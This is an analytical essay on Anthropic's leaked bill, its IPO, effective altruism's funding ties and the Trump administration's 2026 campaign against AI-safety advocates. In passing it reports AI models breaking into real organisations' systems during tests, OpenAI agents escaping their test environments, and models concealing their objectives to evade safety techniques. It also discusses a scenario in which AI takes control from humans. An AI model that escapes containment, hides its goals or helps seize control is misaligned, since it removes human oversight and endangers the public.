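On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

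Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others, but because it would have displaced so much state law, he could not say it was clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that states might lose the power to stop a dangerous AI system while the federal government faced an enormously high bar for doing so. The draft was damaging for Anthropic, which justifies itself partly by its influence on the law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

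Calvin also complained about a letter to Congress concerning incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the letter, Anthropic wrote that a misconfigured test explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. It later retreated from this claim, and its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the behaviour misaligned. Amodei accepted responsibility for the letter too, but he denied that it and the draft bill were typical. He thought that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed Calvin's list.

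In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that it said existed even within its own organisation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) found that risks took up about 94 of some 300 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

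The length is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, and a company that leaves something out invites lawsuits. The details are better evidence. Anthropic disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It added that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mowshowitz still thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal business.

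Anthropic still sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, and the price rose 17 percent that day, which valued the company at about $1.76 trillion. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September.

The harshest criticism came from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted AI companies to compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

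The most careful company can also be the most dangerous one, because it is ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful leader has a 50 percent chance of building superintelligence first and a 10 percent chance of losing control of it if it does. The chance that this company causes a disaster is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent. A reckless rival that is twice as likely to lose control, but has only a 20 percent chance of getting there first, has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent chance of causing one. Anyone who argues that cautious developers should lead has to accept this possibility and show that a careless company would otherwise have taken the leader's place.

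### The founders' and employees' pledges

The seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth from the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each holds about 240 million shares. Together they own about 1.68 billion. At the offer price of $83, 80 percent of those shares, or 1.344 billion, are worth about $112 billion. Each founder would keep about $4 billion.

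The value of the founders' pledge changes by more than $1.3 billion for every dollar change in the share price. Sataua (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that it was worth nearly that much at the last private share price. The shares fell below $83 within a week of the offering, then recovered. By 4 December they were about 45 percent above $83, which would make the pledge worth around $162 billion. The prospectus describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, so no charity has a legal claim on the money.

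Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amodei says employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches some of their gifts at up to three to one, so $1 million from an employee could bring a charity $4 million. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

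Nobody knows how much of this will go to causes that effective altruists favour. Peter Singer called it "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty, and animal charities are hopeful too. Even a small share would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If the founders gave away 5 percent of the $112 billion each year, they would give $5.6 billion, about three times what Manifund expects the field's main donors to give in 2026. A fifth of that amount would roughly match Coefficient Giving's planned spending on AI for the year.

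### The conflict of interest

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists now have too many ties to AI companies to restrain them, and are too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post, explains how the financial half of this charge could be true without corruption or threats, even if all the donors mean well. People who grew rich from Anthropic shares will naturally support work they find sensible, such as tests that fit the company's scaling policy or research that makes its models more reliable. They will less often support groups like PauseAI, which want Anthropic to stop. Over several years, the groups that accept Anthropic will grow and the others will stay small, and a director who plans to apply for money may leave criticism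 of the company out of a report.

Suppose an evaluation group finds a serious fault in a new Claude model a week before its release. If the group publishes its finding, the release may be delayed and the share price may fall. A fall of $10 would cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $13 billion. That would reduce the wealth of the group's own donors and the future income of every other charity they support, including those that buy malaria nets. An effective altruist who compares causes by expected value might count that loss as a reason for silence. Donors can reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares before they make grants, so that their grantees have no financial interest in the share price, but the grantees would still depend on the donors' goodwill.

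There is little evidence so far that money has silenced people. Tallinn and Moskovitz have owned Anthropic shares for years, and Tallinn has continued to fund efforts to restrict AI. Calvin, Mowshowitz and Adler have spoken openly. But those years are a weak test of whether money silences people, because the sums were much smaller and the largest donors had made their fortunes elsewhere. The conflict of interest will grow as Anthropic's own founders and staff become the main donors.

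Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the broader charge that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This reasonably describes AI safety, where donors, grantees and company staff often know each other. It does not fit GiveWell's $276 million for nets in the Congo, most of which came from Coefficient.

### Would utilitarians hand the future to AI?

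Dan Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes the other half of Williams's charge at length. It criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel. The theory gives no special weight to humans, so if AI systems can feel, their pleasure counts as much as anyone's. If they can also feel far more pleasure than people do, and exist in far greater numbers on the same energy, then maximising wellbeing means giving them everything. Hendrycks fears that AI could become a real "utility monster", an imaginary creature that turns resources into pleasure with extreme efficiency and that philosophers have long used as an objection to utilitarianism.

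He supports this with *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who renamed the monster a "super-beneficiary". They discuss giving such minds 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent, as a compromise that could satisfy both utilitarians and people who care mainly about humanity. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, though by Bostrom's old estimate of 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, 0.01 percent of it would be a billion stars. He also argues that the division still shows what utilitarians prioritize, and that nobody controls events precisely enough to guarantee humans their small share.

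In Hendrycks's most plausible scenario, voters decide to keep humans permanently in charge and to limit the power of AI. A utilitarian at an AI company might regard this as a disastrous "lock-in" that deprives the universe of nearly all its possible happiness. Without wanting anyone to die, this person might then release systems able to take control, accepting some risk of human extinction. Hendrycks calls this an insider threat and thinks the government may eventually have to block utilitarians' influence within AI companies. He would prefer AI systems to follow "Eigenism", a theory in which a person's concern for others depends on how closely they are connected.

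The people who have most openly accepted AI replacing humans are not effective altruists. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, said that human extinction would be "OK" if people were really holding the universe back. Larry Page has reportedly argued that AI should replace humans. Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, thinks that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay attached to the human form. These men value intelligence or evolution rather than total wellbeing, and accelerationists define themselves partly by opposing effective altruism.

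Among people closer to the movement, Hendrycks cites the utilitarian Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. He also cites Tom Davidson, who wrote that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI. Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator, which makes the claim much less shocking.

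Hendrycks relies on the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5 percent accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These figures are Critch's impressions of the whole industry, and they do not show how many of the 10 percent are utilitarians or effective altruists. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names at AI companies would endorse human extinction. He has advised Musk's AI company, a competitor of Anthropic, though this does not affect whether his philosophy is sound.

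Carlsmith, for example, is a longtermist who rejects the conclusion. He takes seriously the idea that AI systems may deserve moral concern, but he also counts the extinction or complete disempowerment of humanity as a catastrophe, and thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism allows for moral constraints, and killing or disempowering everyone would violate any plausible set of them.

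Even a strict total utilitarian has a strong reason to delay handing control to AI. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything, and a premature handover could fill the galaxies with machines that feel nothing. By Bostrom's 2003 calculation, removing even a one percent chance of that mistake is worth a delay of ten million years. People who reason this way should want to keep humans in control at least until that question is answered.

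This reply fails in the case Hendrycks describes, where humans intend to keep control forever and waiting will not help. A utilitarian who was sure that AI systems could be happy and that people would never share power with them would have a reason to act against the majority. Few people are likely to be sure of both. But a few have published arguments that come close, so the movement's defenders cannot dismiss the problem by saying that nobody thinks this way. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post by an effective altruist who had earlier complained of unfair stereotypes, called Hendrycks's article well informed and told fellow members to be ready with an answer.

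## The Trump administration's attack on effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026 the Trump administration publicly attacked effective altruism. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction that drew worldwide attention, and the leaders of the biggest AI companies had called for slower development. Trump called the danger a hoax. His officials and allies blamed the alarm on effective altruists, whom they accused of controlling the AI safety movement, serving certain companies, helping China and working for the Democrats.

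### Sacks, Hegseth and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Much of the argument came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to be Trump's AI czar and still advises him. He says organisations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which pushes for strict rules that would hold back American companies (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

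The administration also quarreled with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. In February, seven months before the wider campaign, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (quoted in Forlini).

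The courts have split on whether the designations were lawful. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in mid-November that the ruling still stood.

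Hegseth's explanation of the dispute is doubtful. Surveillance and autonomous weapons worry civil liberties groups and AI ethics researchers at least as much as they worry longtermists, and neither of Anthropic's two conditions depends on a belief in superintelligence.

### Coxon's resignation

Events that summer had already made people nervous. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into real systems. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models about a week later.

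On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on the first stage of model training, posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reported that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, though one user can account for several views. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post got about 6 million views.

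paddo thinks the difference lay in the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was correct, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports his admission that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went less far and said the time called for "extreme caution".

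### What the executives asked for

OpenAI spoke up first. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Dario Amodei made a much more detailed proposal three days later.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the OpenAI agents had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not deceive or act in the world coherently, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argued that researchers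 could learn a great deal from current models in an extra year or two.

The others followed within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m. on 12 September, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction at 7 p.m. The positions collected in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) show that they did not all want the same thing. The table adds Coxon's own suggestion for comparison.

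| Person | What he wanted |
|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Costly action, perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside every leading company; shared standards and speed limits among democracies; then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress that is still rapid but slower than it could be; national safety requirements; shared ways to track recursive self-improvement |
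| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Talks among the companies' leaders; a week or two for competitors to test each new model |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A standards body, probably paid for by the industry, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Deliberate pacing", but with universities and many countries taking part |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No coordinated slowdown; each company should set its own safe pace |
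| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No new laws, because market forces are enough |

Only Coxon raised the possibility of a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Anthropic's only unilateral step was to admit evaluators. paddo concluded that Amodei had accepted Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite. That is a little harsh, because a binding limit on speed would be a large change. But Amodei made the limit depend on other companies and governments, and Coxon complained that the companies always find a reason to continue.

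### The administration's reply

Trump answered in a post on Monday 14 September: "The claim that 'AI is going to take over the World' is a Hoax." Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) describes this post and two others. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation.

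The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference and put him on speakerphone. *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit* (Compton, 2026) presents the call as a rebuff to the executives who had asked for stronger safeguards. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the push to slow down was either political or a Chinese scheme. Huang was more generous and acknowledged Coxon's courage, but he thought the panic forced a false choice between fast progress and safety.

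In 2026 the Trump administration ran a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. As part of it, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

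The following week, a memo about the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House. He claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of its network. He called the family ties between Anthropic and the movement's donors "the Anthropic knot". He also accused effective altruists of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans.

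Parts of this are caricatures of real positions. Effective altruists do think that a child in the Congo matters as much as one in Ohio, and many donate accordingly. Some worry about shrimp. But members of Giving What We Can gave four times as much to global health as to animal welfare in 2025, and the mosquito nets that GiveWell buys protect families. The charge about future people fits strong longtermists, who are only part of the movement. The author also listed abortion and veganism without tying either to Amodei, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried without connecting him to the rest.

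The administration singled out Amodei for political reasons as much as philosophical ones. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slower pace of AI development. But Trump's circle already saw Anthropic as full of Biden-era liberals, and months earlier White House officials had advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

### Was the resignation staged?

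In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026), a computer scientist who wants to build AGI, argued on 15 September that an effective altruist network had helped orchestrate Coxon's exit. He first cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship, before Coxon worked on large language models, at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. The college has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to the Capital Research Center. Goertzel concedes that this figure is "online gossip at this point", because the records no longer seem to be public.

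Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change those companies from within. He infers that Coxon did this and timed his departure for maximum effect. He also grants that Coxon's fears seem sincere.

Some evidence suggests that the publicity was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. The news site Pirate Wires later reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, had been booking his interviews, although he had said he was not working with any third party. One of the site's anonymous sources said that DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares of MIRI, which overlapped with the announcement. A reader copied the report to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic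 researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026).

paddo had answered the point about timing before Pirate Wires published. An agreed publication time is normal for anyone who leaves a job with a message, and Amodei's essay had a coordinated launch too. paddo admitted that nobody had answered the claims about funding, but thought them thin. Coxon also gave something up. He left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

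"Staged" covers several claims. Coxon very probably had help with publicity, and if Pirate Wires is right, he was not candid about it. Goertzel also rightly notes that many people took Coxon for an engineer frightened by the work itself, when he may have already been afraid when he arrived. That possibility makes his resignation weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies. He had also been at Anthropic only briefly, with accounts ranging from six weeks to four months.

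None of this casts doubt on what his colleagues said. A publicist could not easily get the head of alignment science at a company weeks from a share offering to announce a 10 percent chance of extinction. A critic could reply that Hubinger once worked at MIRI and so belongs to the same network. That would explain his belief but would not make his account of Anthropic's plans false.

### Do effective altruists control the safety movement?

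Wang (2026) makes the fullest case that effective altruists coordinated the calls to slow AI, in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative student paper The Stanford Review. The article begins with the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees of the leading laboratories asked the government to slow automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise the letter. Encode takes money from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight with Steven Adler, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, later worked for the donor group Longview Philanthropy, and advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

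These ties are real, and funding records support the general picture. Coefficient alone supplied about 72 percent of known donations to AI safety in 2025. Supporters sometimes make a similar point with pride. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at effective altruism's New York conference in October, said nobody would take the issue seriously today without the movement's pioneers, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

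Other connections Wang draws are weak. Wang cites Adler's past job at the Roots of Progress Institute, but the institute promotes technological progress, so working there is poor evidence of a plot against it. Wang also cites Adler's donation to a political committee funded mostly by Anthropic. But Adler is among Anthropic's harshest critics, and a donor can support the same committee as a company without working with that company.

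Wang also finds it telling that Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after the July disclosure, and that Anthropic is the second-largest source of his campaign money. It is the largest source for Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced a bill the same day. But companies usually give to legislators who already work on their industry, so the donations may have followed their interest in AI. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an older one, which explains how he could introduce it so quickly without any coordination.

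A bigger difficulty is that many people voice the same fear and owe the movement nothing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did not need Moskovitz's money to become famous. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, is not an effective altruist, and neither is Musk by any useful definition. Senator Ted Cruz, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's influence in 2024, called Coxon's posts "scary as hell". Effective altruists paid for a large part of the organised movement and trained many of its staff, but they do not control who agrees with it.

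Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement was more than AI safety and that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. He is right about past funding, but Coefficient, the movement's largest donor, budgeted $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 and expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, so the gap has closed there.

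### Do the warnings serve the companies?

On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal would prove to be a "bid for regulatory capture" or a trick to sway the midterm elections. Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, thought Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

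Some critics who fear the technology agree with part of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Nadella similarly objected that a handful of entities could not be in charge.

A leading company might like a shared slowdown because it could lengthen its lead. In a hypothetical case, the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both go at half speed, the rival needs twelve months to reach the point where the leader is today, so the lead doubles. If only the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up after twelve months. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

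The proposal did suit Anthropic, and Musk had an interest as well, since Anthropic rents a great deal of data centre capacity from him. But a proposal can be both profitable and right, and the profit motive doesn't easily explain some of the behaviour that autumn. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and OpenAI then paused its largest training runs for eleven days. The warnings also helped to make Anthropic a target of the government shortly before its share offering, when such a conflict could hurt the sale.

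Sacks's own test gives a mixed result. Both companies let in outside evaluators, but neither has committed to a lasting unilateral slowdown. A company seeking an advantage would act this way, and so would one that sincerely fears being overtaken. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The effect of such legislation on competition will depend on details such as whether it exempts small developers.

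Sacks's charge of commercial self-interest is also hard to reconcile with the memo. If effective altruists care more about shrimp and future people than about Americans, they are unlikely to be a front for a company trying to raise its share price. The two accusations may each be true of different people, but they cannot both be true of the movement as a whole.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

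This is the administration's most serious argument, and Amodei concedes much of it. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further.

If American companies are six months ahead and go at half speed while Chinese companies do not slow down, the lead is gone after a year. The Americans will have made six months' progress in that year instead of twelve, so the slowdown will have gained six months, equal to the original lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. His second step can provide that only if the lead is at least that long. Otherwise he needs his third step, in which China agrees to slow down as well. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having second thoughts.

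Another way to gain time is to lengthen the lead. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Her request makes Trump's suggestion of a Chinese scheme very implausible. Huang, whom Trump chose to telephone, runs the company that would lose those sales. Heck also wanted a national law that requires tests and lets the government block unsafe models.

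The argument from China is strong against a long halt by the United States alone, which is roughly what Coxon's temporary ban would be if other countries did not join. It is much weaker against safety tests and embedded evaluators, which cause some delay, but far less than a lead of several months. It also assumes that whoever builds advanced AI first will control it, which the people giving the warnings dispute.

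### Is it a partisan project?

About 70 percent of the effective altruists who answered the movement's 2024 survey placed themselves on the left, and most members almost certainly vote against Trump. But that does not make fear of AI a Democratic cause. Lieu introduced his bill with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, and Obernolte, who introduced another, is also a Republican. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and that their claims about AI safety are "bullshit".

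Forlini reports a worry that the attacks could undo the emerging consensus on AI rules. If they lead Republican voters to see AI safety as the other side's cause, Trump's allies will have made it the partisan issue they say it is.

The movement also drew criticism from the left in the same weeks. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an essay in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) mocked the administration for "unceasing hostility to both effectiveness and altruism", but also argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The argument fits Bankman-Fried well, since his promise to give away his fortune won him admirers and little scrutiny. It is less convincing for a movement whose best-known pledge is to give away a tenth of one's income.

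Robinson saw the attention as an opportunity. He told AFP that effective altruists' ideas are "just strange enough" that people misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain itself better. The movement has no leader who could speak for everyone in it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks that is good, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

### Money in the midterm elections

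Both sides of the argument spent money on the elections of 3 November. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that oppose strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. Wang traces most of the funding for the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a linked committee, to Public First.

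These figures cover only early commitments, not what the two sides raised later, but at that stage the opponents of strict rules had at least five times as much as the other side. The donations also give some reason to doubt that there was a single industry plot, because Brockman paid to defeat candidates who favour the kind of state laws that OpenAI's policy staff said in September they would continue to support.

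The money on the safety side came from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, and not from the foundations in Sacks's "complex". Nonprofits like Public First Action generally do not have to name their donors. Voters know about the $20 million because Anthropic disclosed it.

Wins and losses by the candidates these groups backed are a poor guide to what voters think about AI, because political committees tend to support people who will probably win anyway, and their advertisements are often about other issues. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, but its advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a technology company that works for the immigration authorities.

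### Did the campaign backfire?

Forlini wrote on 23 September that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll cannot show that the campaign backfired.

For one thing, a single poll cannot show a rise. Pollsters would need to have asked the same question before 14 September, and older polls asked different ones. In May 2023, for example, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. Different people may agree with "could threaten" than with "at least a moderate risk", so the similarity of the two figures doesn't establish that opinion has hardly moved in three years.

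Even a clear rise in fear could have several causes. In little more than two months, Americans had heard about agents that broke into real companies, a resignation whose news reached over 100 million people, and four famous executives who wanted to slow down. Any of these could have frightened people more than a post about Americanism. The campaign may also have worked, and fear might have risen further without it. Forlini's article appeared only nine days after Trump's first posts, so the poll covered at most the start of the campaign.

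An experiment like the one Hoes and Gilardi ran on headlines about extinction could separate these effects. Researchers would show the administration's posts to some participants, chosen at random, and then ask all participants how much they fear AI and what they think of effective altruists. Reporting Republicans' answers separately would be useful, since the campaign most needs to persuade them.
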